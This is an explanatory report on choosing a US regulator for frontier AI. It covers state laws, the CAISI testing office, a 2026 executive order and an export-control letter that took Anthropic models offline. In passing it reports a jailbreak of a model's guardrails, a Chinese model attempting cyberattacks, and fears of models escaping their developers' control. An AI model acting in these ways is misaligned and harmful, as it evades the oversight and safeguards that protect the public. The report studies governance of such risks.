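# Which regulator should oversee frontier AI: a new agency or an existing one, and what telecom history shows about jurisdiction

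## What would a frontier AI regulator do, and what is turf?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, most of them American, and the best known are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. US laws and bills usually define these models by the amount of computation used to train them. The common threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations, which only the largest training runs reach. These laws and bills respond to fears that a model could break into computer systems, escape the control of the company that built it, or help someone make a biological weapon.

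A government that wants to oversee frontier AI companies has to give that power to a department, commission or office, either new or existing, which this report calls the host agency. Congress has not chosen one. The choice is difficult partly because "oversight" covers several jobs, and an agency that is good at one can be very bad at another.

### The jobs

Early proposals already divided up the regulator's work. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) separated writing safety standards from making companies follow them, with enforcement options ranging from voluntary certification through penalties to a licence to develop or deploy a model. State laws have since made these tasks more concrete. Illinois's law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, goes furthest. It was the third such state law, after California's and New York's, and the first to require a yearly outside audit (Levi,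 Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The right-hand column below follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as the state Senate passed it.

| Job | What it takes | Who does it in Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting standards | Measurement scientists; power to write binding rules | Nobody. Each large developer writes its own safety plan and must then follow it |
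| Receiving safety plans and incident reports | Staff who understand them; secure handling | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Testing models | Scarce engineers; guaranteed access; security clearances | No state body. Developers describe how they use third parties |
| Licensing outside auditors | Enough skill to recheck an auditor's work | Nobody. The developer hires an auditor who meets conditions in the statute |
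| Ordering a model withdrawn | An explicit legal power; evidence that will stand up in court | Nobody |
| Punishing violations | Litigators; penalties large enough to notice | The attorney general, in court; the agency for missing or false registration filings |

Half of the entries in that column are "nobody", even though this is the strictest state law in the country. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that the audit and safety-plan duties don't start until January 1, 2028.

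Setting standards means deciding what counts as safe enough, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would give that decision to a federal regulator. In ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the regulator holds every developer's safety plan to a minimum in five areas (mass-casualty weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research, manipulation, and loss of control), revises the minimum on a fixed cycle and never lowers it. Nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that standard tests become too easy as models improve, that testers don't report the uncertainty in their results, and that a certificate is out of date as soon as the developer changes the model. Nguyen has done this work for the government as the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi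 as chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Binding standards also need the backing of a legislature. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, points to *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision after which US courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. If an existing agency regulated AI by stretching an old law, without a new one being passed, its rules would therefore be more open to legal challenge than if a statute explicitly gave it that power.

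A reporting system needs deadlines and a definition of an incident, and the definition can take years to settle. In California, reports go to the state Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days of an incident, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. Illinois allows 72 hours. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and that four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable attack.

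A regulator would need the most for testing. Outside testers now get access to a frontier model at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. Few people can do the work well, and the companies employ a growing share of them. The results may themselves be dangerous. A foreign government would like to read a test showing that a model can design a pathogen, and Nguyen and colleagues expect that a body with early access to every lab's models would become a prime target for spies. The testers therefore need security clearances, and the body needs to set rules about who can see what before it has its first classified finding.

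ARI thinks the government can keep deep expertise but probably cannot examine every developer in every risk area all the time, so private auditors might one day take on some of the work. Its blueprint lets them check whether a developer follows its own plan, but the government always decides whether the plan is good enough. The agency still needs technical staff for the delegated work, because it cannot tell a good auditor from a lenient one unless it can repeat the audit. Nguyen and colleagues cite credit-rating agencies as a warning: the companies whose bonds they rated also paid them, and public trust in the ratings collapsed in 2008. Illinois forbids auditors from having a financial stake in the developer or charging fees that depend on the result. However, the developer still picks and pays the auditor, who has a reason to be lenient if they want next year's contract.

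Withdrawing a model takes few staff but a lot of legal authority. The EU already has this power. *Article 93* of its AI Act says only that the European Commission "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but providers that don't comply can be fined. ARI's proposal for the United States is a halt order that would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court, where it would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. That evidence would have to come from testing, so an agency with the power to halt models but no testers of its own would depend on another organization's testers.

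Illinois caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a first penalty would be less than 0.2 percent of their yearly revenue. EU fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

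The skills and powers a frontier AI regulator would need are spread across different agencies. In the United States, NIST has measurement scientists but no power to punish anyone. The intelligence agencies have clearances and secure rooms, but they don't regulate companies. Prosecutors and consumer-protection agencies have litigators but few people who can analyze how a model works. Some proposals accept this split and divide the work. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes that a government body issue licences, approved private auditors do the checking, and a technical agency such as NIST write the standards.

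### The developer and the use

Much AI regulation already exists, and most of it concerns what people do with AI. For example, a company might build a tool that reads chest X-rays and drafts the radiologist's report, using a general model that another company trained. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review the tool because software with a medical purpose can be a medical device. But the FDA has authority only over software that meets the legal definition of a device, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains, and Congress excluded several kinds of health software from that definition in 2016.

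The FDA has experience with AI in its own field. MedTech Dive reports that the agency has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, though none so far that uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The model underneath the X-ray tool is harder to oversee. In August 2026, the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* suggested that developers of general models could voluntarily file confidential information about them, so that the agency's reviewers would know what a device contains. The agency's page on the paper leaves open whether its existing legal powers would cover the approaches under discussion.

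Other sector regulators are in the same position. A banking regulator can ask a bank why it refused a loan, whatever software the bank used, because its statute covers the loan. A general model has no single purpose for such a statute to cover. Some of the worst frontier risks also involve no customer, and so no device sale or loan to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the examples of a developer that lets a foreign state steal a powerful algorithm, one that fails to screen out a saboteur among its staff, and one that runs a strong model in-house to make money on the markets. They propose regulating the company itself, for instance any that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development, much as US law regulates many financial firms by their size.

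The AI Now Institute argues instead that the risks of AI depend closely on where people deploy it, which is what sector regulators know about. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because some risks arise where AI is used and others arise at the developer. The FDA is a sensible body to handle a wrong diagnosis in a hospital, but a hospital regulator won't see the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from a developer. Which regulator should oversee developers is still an open question.

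### Kinds of host agency

An executive department, such as Commerce or the Treasury, is run by a secretary whom the president appoints and can dismiss. It has money, lawyers and direct access to the White House, and its priorities can change with an election.

An independent commission has several members who serve fixed terms and decide by vote. Examples are the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive conduct across most of the economy. The president could formerly remove their members only for cause, meaning misconduct or neglect, and that protection was a major reason to make an agency a commission.

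A legislature can also put an office inside an existing department. The Commerce Department has two relevant offices, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a state example, a new office with rulemaking power inside the Department of Financial Services. Such an office can start quickly because it uses the department's payroll and legal staff, but the department can also give it too little money or staff to do its job.

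The last form is a self-regulatory organization, a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government supervisor. The usual model is FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. According to Claims Journal (2026), FINRA derives its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

### Turf, and some words that go with it

Turf is the jurisdiction an agency holds or claims, and defends against other agencies. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives, spent years claiming overlapping parts of the crypto-asset market. Choosing an AI regulator raises the same issue because existing agencies already have authority over particular uses of AI. Creating a new agency requires defining its jurisdiction and may require moving work out of an old one, as the AI Now Institute observes. States have turf too. A federal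 AI statute could displace the Illinois act, which lawyers call preemption, or it could leave states free to demand more than the federal minimum, as ARI prefers.

Regulatory capacity is the staff, money, technical skill, access to information and legal power that an agency can actually use. The EU's AI Office has held strong legal powers over general models since August 2, 2026, yet Christoph describes its unit for the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation that the EU expand its supervisory staff to at least 160 by 2030. A staff shortage can make a rule ineffective even if it stays in force. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal under which CAISI must test each frontier model before release, but the developer may release it anyway if CAISI misses the deadline. If CAISI had too few testers, the rule could delay releases without ensuring that models are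 tested.

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The AI Now Institute sees this danger in the FDA's funding. By one 2022 estimate, fees from the companies under review paid for 65 percent of the agency's work, and the agency negotiates with those companies over how to spend the fees. This arrangement gives the companies a way to influence the agency, but it doesn't establish whether they use it.

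An enforcement gap is harmful conduct that no agency has both the power and the will to pursue. Consumer chatbots that give medical advice may be falling into one. According to MedTech Dive, they are currently outside the FDA's purview. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) disputes this. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as something other than a diagnostic tool, and the center argues that a maker's description of its product is not enough to escape FDA regulation. A patient who gets bad advice is in much the same position whether the FDA lacks the power to regulate these chatbots or has it and has not used it.

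Convergence is the merging of telephone, broadcasting and computer services that governments had regulated separately. A phone call made over the internet is the standard example.

### Why telecoms, and where the comparison fails

For most of the twentieth century the boundaries in communications were fairly clear. A telephone company was a common carrier, which special rules required to serve everyone on fair terms. A broadcaster held a licence to use part of the radio spectrum. A computer company had effectively no regulator of its own. Then digital networks began to carry calls, television and data over the same wires, and regulators found that a single service could fall under two sets of rules, or under none. General-purpose AI raises a similar problem when one model answers questions about tumours, mortgages and computer code. Governments responded to convergence in communications in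 different ways. Some merged their regulators, some left them to fight over jurisdiction, and some tried to draw a line between types of service. There are decades of results from these choices to study, but no comparable record for an AI regulator.

The telecom comparison is weak in one large respect, because telecom regulators did not exist to prevent a catastrophe. They mostly set prices and shared out spectrum, though they had some safety duties, such as making sure that emergency calls went through. If a regulator let a telephone company overcharge, it could find the error in the accounts and order a refund, but a regulator that failed to prevent an epidemic could not undo the harm. Telecom regulators also did not have to search companies' products for dangerous abilities that the companies might not know about, or keep the findings from foreign spies.

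The telecom record shows how agencies behave when a technology crosses the boundaries between their jurisdictions, including what they defend, whom they listen to and how many engineers they keep, but it is poor evidence about whether any agency can catch a dangerous model in time. Nuclear power regulation is a closer comparison on that point. Ball and Ramakrishnan place it at the strict end of the possible approaches to frontier AI, with a licence for each site, continuous inspection and security clearances for staff.

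## Who oversees frontier AI in the United States now?

No statute authorizes a federal agency to test a frontier model against the developer's wishes, license it, or withdraw it because it is dangerous. But on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter, relying on export law, that led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models for all customers worldwide. Much of US oversight similarly uses powers that Congress created for other purposes, and most of the rest depends on agreements that the companies can leave.

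| Federal body | What it can do | Legal basis | What it can't do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI (Commerce) | Test models that developers agree to share | Agreements with companies; no statute of its own | Demand access, or block a release |
| BIS (Commerce) | Impose an export licence requirement on a model by letter | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations | Restrict use by Americans at home |
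| National Security Agency (NSA) | Decide which models count as "covered" | June 2026 executive order | Make a developer submit a model |
| Treasury | Lead a clearinghouse for software flaws; help run the pre-release framework | June 2026 executive order | Make a developer take part |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Give binding orders to civilian federal agencies; help run the framework | Cybersecurity law; June 2026 executive order | Give orders to AI developers |
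| FTC | Sue a developer that deceives its customers | Federal Trade Commission Act | License models or approve releases |
| Justice Department | Prosecute people who use AI to break into computers; challenge state AI laws | Criminal law; December 2025 executive order | Set safety rules for developers |

### The testing office

CAISI is the closest thing to a frontier AI agency, but it does not regulate anyone. Mitchell recounts in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) that the Commerce Department created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, at President Joe Biden's direction. It is part of NIST and has always depended on companies' consent. According to EA Crux Project's *US AISI*, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first formal access agreements on August 29, 2024, and the institute published its first joint evaluation with its British counterpart that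 November.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said at the time. NIST (2025) called the center the industry's main contact in the government. The center continued testing under its new name, and in May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It also kept running a taskforce that provides expertise it lacks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health.

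CAISI has very little money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts that at about an eighth of what the British institute gets. On June 25, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that figure "insufficient" and offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. He withdrew both because, he said, nobody could yet tell how much money or how many experts the job would take.

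The center also went through three heads in four months. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. The department told Mitchell only that it had decided to go in a different direction. In a letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that the administration ousted Burns after four days, and that many people blamed its hostility to Anthropic for his removal. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) first reported Fall's resignation in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been the center's acting head since then.

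By that time the White House had also restricted what the center could publish. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June 9 Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out a new executive order. Later in June, *CAISI Letter* (2026), a Senate letter from Senator Budd's office, praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese and American models. In July CAISI and the British institute still released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But Khanna complained in August that the center no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the administration's AI plan called for that work.

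Outsiders can't easily judge how good CAISI's testing is. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* examined OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable. Both companies list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found but none that CAISI found. This may mean that CAISI's testing is weaker, but the companies might also have left out findings that the US government wanted to keep quiet.

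### The June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software, and several agencies took an interest in testing. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director discussed having the Pentagon lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). A draft executive order then would have given the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to examine new models. CyberScoop reported that President Donald Trump postponed the order in May, hours before its planned announcement.

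The draft order changed in two ways before Trump signed it on June 2. The review period fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had pressed for 14. The Commerce Department was also added to the chain of consultation, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Media reports say David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI czar in March, held up the first version. He dropped his opposition after the review period was shortened, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

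The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, in consultation with Commerce and two White House offices. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

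This framework is narrow as well as voluntary. Only cyber ability makes a model "covered", which excludes a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The order also doesn't specify what happens if the government still objects after the 30 days. In the Brennan Center's reading, the developer could apparently go ahead, at the risk of retaliation.

The order also put the Treasury in charge of an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, where developers and operators of essential services share the software flaws that AI finds and coordinate repairs. The deadline was July 2. The White House announced the clearinghouse in mid-July, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

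The Treasury was an odd choice to lead on cybersecurity when CISA exists for that purpose. The Brennan Center, which is sharply critical of the administration, plausibly suggests that CISA was in no condition to lead. Under Trump, it had lost one in three employees and almost every senior career official. It had gone without a Senate-confirmed head since he took office, and the White House proposed cutting another $700 million in its latest budget. The NSA escaped deep cuts but lost its leadership in a political purge in 2025. The Treasury knows the threats to banks, but the Brennan Center doubts that it has the expertise to lead on AI risks across the government.

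### Export law as an off switch

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a power that the order doesn't mention. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with guardrails for public use. A company, reportedly Amazon, told senior officials that researchers had found a way around those guardrails. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The company's contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

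The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, from accessing either model. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that a particular item now needs an export licence. The requirement applies immediately, whereas BIS normally changes its export rules by publishing a regulation, often after a period for public comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. It had never used one to control access to an AI model.

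Export law was appealing because CAISI could test a model but not stop it, the June order disclaimed any licensing power, and Congress had passed nothing that covered the case. According to Sacks, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and it refused. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. An "is informed" letter let the government act the same day without settling this dispute in front of anyone.

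The letter's legal footing is less secure. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but it found no precedent for using that ground to require a licence for every foreign person.

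The hardest legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and the customer receives only its answers. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website when it sent the letter. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Rozenshtein calls the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face. He thinks a control on the weights alone would be the cleanest fit, though it would have blocked only Anthropic's foreign engineers and not ordinary users.

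Anthropic negotiated with the government rather than going to court. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, did sue, asking a court to throw out the order as beyond the government's authority. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 but kept the controls on Fable 5. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them.

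The episode gave BIS more power than export law provides. The letter covered foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. If a developer can check nationality reliably, the next letter would leave the model running for everyone in the United States, including any American criminals. It would also do nothing about a model that escaped its developer's control in the United States.

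### What Congress heard about the letter

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered questions about the episode at a House hearing (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said that an "is informed" letter doesn't need their formal approval and that this one had not gone through an interagency review. Asked whether BIS had analysed the models itself, he said that risk assessment belonged to another part of the Commerce Department, CAISI. He denied that a phone call had prompted the letter.

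If CAISI did supply the analysis, the public cannot check it, because the White House had reportedly stopped the center's public reports days earlier. The arrangement also divided responsibility among several offices. A complaint went to the Treasury secretary, one Commerce office was responsible for the assessment, another ran the controls, and the three departments that know most about foreign weapons programs did not have to sign anything. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler answered that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security."

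BIS already had problems of its own when it took on frontier models. In April, Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) described licensing delays, staff departures and a lack of policy direction there. The Center for Strategic and International Studies found that BIS had added no company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Kessler was at the hearing to ask for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. Even $122 million is twelve times CAISI's budget, so the Commerce Department spends far more on enforcing export controls than on testing frontier models.

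### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6. But on June 26, the day Anthropic won partial relief, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had requested the limited release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report that the administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

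The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these events amount to licensing in all but name, since the government now influences which models are released, when, and who sees them first. The text of the June order is evidence against this view, as is OpenAI's formal agreement to the delay. But Kessler's testimony supports the think tank's view. When a congressman asked him what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he replied that developers now know the bureau can restrict a model's spread if they ignore the process in the June order. A developer that expects such a letter will treat a request as an instruction. This pressure may not last, because the threat depends on a reading of export law that a court could reject.

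Only the government and the participating companies can see what the White House framework for testing AI models asks for. An official told CBS News that it was final in early August (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House still had not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to release the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

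Control has since moved closer to the president. On September 29 Trump hosted technology executives at the White House for a safety accord, and Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and the administration has not explained how it will monitor them. A few days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, to coordinate the federal effort. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’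 as US races ahead in AI*. The Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments, which had the main civilian roles in June, are not represented among the four leaders.

By November, CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials had recently asked it to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials told the Associated Press this on condition of anonymity. Critics fear that political staff could soften the center's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring it money and prominence. Its funding is still $10 million a year.

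Between May and October 2026, the leading role in plans for frontier AI passed from the Pentagon to a group of three agencies and then to a White House force. The one intervention that took a model offline came from a department with only a consultative role in the testing framework. These moves are on the record, but the motives behind them are uncertain because accounts of rivalry among the agencies come mostly from unnamed officials.

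### Where the states put the job

The three states with laws on frontier developers assign oversight in two ways. New York's RAISE Act relies on a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Under California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, an emergency agency receives incident reports and the attorney general enforces the law in court.

These choices suit different jobs. An emergency office can alert hospitals, police and utilities when a report comes in, but it has little experience of examining companies. A financial supervisor examines companies routinely and can adjust some requirements through rulemaking, without going back to the legislature. New York's office is therefore the closest thing in the country to a dedicated frontier AI regulator. It has no track record yet, because the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The main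 duties under Illinois's law start a year later. As of December 2026, California's law is the only one of the three in force.

The federal government wants to displace such state laws. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order against what the administration calls a "patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes". According to TokenRing's *America's AI Gambit* (2025), the order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy or that the administration considers unconstitutional. The order also directed the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, from the law firm Lathrop GPM, presents the June 2026 order as building on this one.

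An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. The second argument is difficult because Congress has passed no law on frontier models.

Congress could settle the matter by passing a law. A bipartisan draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would suspend state laws on developing AI models for three years but leave state laws on using AI in place. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), it would also establish CAISI in statute and have it develop standards and oversee outside auditors. A House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft in its existing form, while the Republican majority leader, Steve Scalise, wanted it to override more state law. Other bills, including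 the FRONTIER Act, would assign oversight differently. Akin Gump also saw the little time left in the current Congress as an obstacle. That Congress ends on January 3, 2027, two days after New York's law takes effect.

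## Why should it matter which agency holds a power?

The power to halt a dangerous AI model would produce different results at the Commerce Department, the FTC or a new agency, even if Congress worded the law identically, because each agency has its own staff, habits and other duties. Most research on this is about agencies that inspect oil rigs, pay pensions or supervise banks. Some of it covers what happens inside an agency that takes on a new task, and some covers what happens when several agencies share one.

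### Agencies turn down work

Scholars generally agree that they don't know what a typical agency tries to maximize, and the evidence that agencies seek to expand their power is mixed, according to Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*. The economist William Niskanen gave the best-known version of the common assumption that agencies always want more jurisdiction. He argued in 1971 that officials pursue some mix of salary, perks, reputation and power, and that a bigger budget helps with most of these.

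The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered the main alternative in *Bureaucracy* (1989), arguing that agencies care more about autonomy than about size. Autonomy means, roughly, having a job that is clearly the agency's own, that its staff know how to do, and that outsiders mostly leave alone. Agencies will fight for such a task and try to avoid one that would bring rivals, critics or unfamiliar work. The policy consultant who blogs as davekasten collects several of Wilson's examples in a review. The armed services accepted smaller budgets in exchange for less oversight by the Pentagon. The FBI did not want money for narcotics investigations because drug trafficking, unlike a kidnapping, could not be "solved". The Agriculture Department tried to give away the food stamp program, which was two-thirds of its budget.

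The Social Security Administration shows what can happen when Congress gives an agency a task that doesn't suit it. Its staff were proud of getting pension checks to old people on time, and they welcomed longer opening hours. Then Congress told them to run disability benefits as well, and employees who had seen themselves as helping the public had to question whether each applicant was really too disabled to work. Morale collapsed, the agency missed its deadlines, and it fought with Congress for years.

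Agencies have also told courts that they lack a power. Gersen cites a case, decided by the Supreme Court in 2007, in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) argued that it had no jurisdiction over greenhouse gases. The FDA said for many years that it could not regulate tobacco, and later claimed that it could. Agencies may refuse a power for reasons other than a wish for autonomy. President George W. Bush, who could dismiss the EPA's head, opposed mandatory limits on carbon dioxide while the agency was making its argument.

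Wilson's theory is easier to apply after the event than before it. Once an agency has accepted or refused a task, one can always explain the choice by saying that the task did or didn't suit it. To predict the choice, one has to know beforehand what the staff regard as their real work. Wilson doubted that a general theory of organizations would ever exist. *Getting Down to Details*, Reason's review of his book, defends economists' theories as explanations of the general relation between governments and agencies, but argues that only detailed knowledge of a particular agency can explain its performance. A legislature choosing a host for frontier AI oversight is choosing a particular agency, so it needs the kind of detail that Wilson collected.

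BIS, the export-control bureau, used export law against Anthropic's models in June 2026, but its head then told Congress that assessing the models' risks was CAISI's job. This may have been an ordinary division of labor, or it may be what Wilson would expect of a bureau that knows how to restrict exports and doesn't want to be responsible for the science.

Reading Wilson changed davekasten's view of how to respond to new threats, which for him include superintelligent computer programs. He used to favor giving the work to existing agencies because that is faster. He now thinks it may be better to set up new agencies that want the job, even if they make plenty of mistakes at first. He doesn't know how to persuade Congress to create them.

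### What a new task does to the old ones

Hyman and Kovacic (2014), in *Why Who Does What Matters*, study how an agency's mix of responsibilities affects its decisions. Their main case is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010. Until then, regulators whose main job was to keep banks solvent also handled much of consumer protection in banking. A supervisor with that job has a reason to tolerate an unfair but profitable fee, because the profit makes the bank safer. A consumer bureau doesn't have that reason, though it may know less about how losing the fee would affect the bank.

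A similar conflict could arise at CAISI. Developers now show it their models voluntarily. If Congress gave it the power to fine them, they would have a reason to show it less. Congress could make access compulsory, but CAISI's staff, like the pension staff, would then be doing a more adversarial job than the one they accepted.

*Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) is the broadest review of the evidence. When an agency has several missions, its staff must work out which comes first, a problem called priority goal ambiguity. Employees put in less effort when they can't tell what counts as success, and two offices may treat similar cases differently. Carrigan tested this with ratings that the George W. Bush administration gave to almost every federal program. Regulators that also did non-regulatory work, such as the Bureau of Land Management, were worse on average at achieving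 their goals than either agencies that mainly regulate or agencies with no important regulatory role. In staff surveys, employees of the mixed agencies were less sure how their work related to the agency's goals, which may explain the difference.

These results are suggestive, but the ratings came from the president's budget office, and a mixed agency may simply have harder work. Managing public land for ranchers, miners and wildlife would be difficult however the agency was organized.

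The history of the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling and collected the government's oil and gas revenue, is a reason to avoid easy conclusions about which agency should hold a power. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, critics said that collecting revenue had made the service a lenient regulator, and the government broke it up. Carrigan's later research cast doubt on that explanation. Different officials ran the two sides of the agency, which had little to do with each other, and before the spill reformers had wanted them to work more closely together. The government had created the service to combine work split between two agencies, because that split was costing it hundreds of millions of dollars a year in lost revenue.

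Agencies also tend to favor goals they can measure. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has traditionally spent much more time on accidents than on long-term health risks, because accidents are easier to identify. The FDA built its reputation on approving new drugs and paid less attention to drugs already on sale. A frontier AI regulator could likewise favor testing models before release over preventing disasters afterwards, because it could easily count the models it tested, but nobody knows how to count the disasters it prevented.

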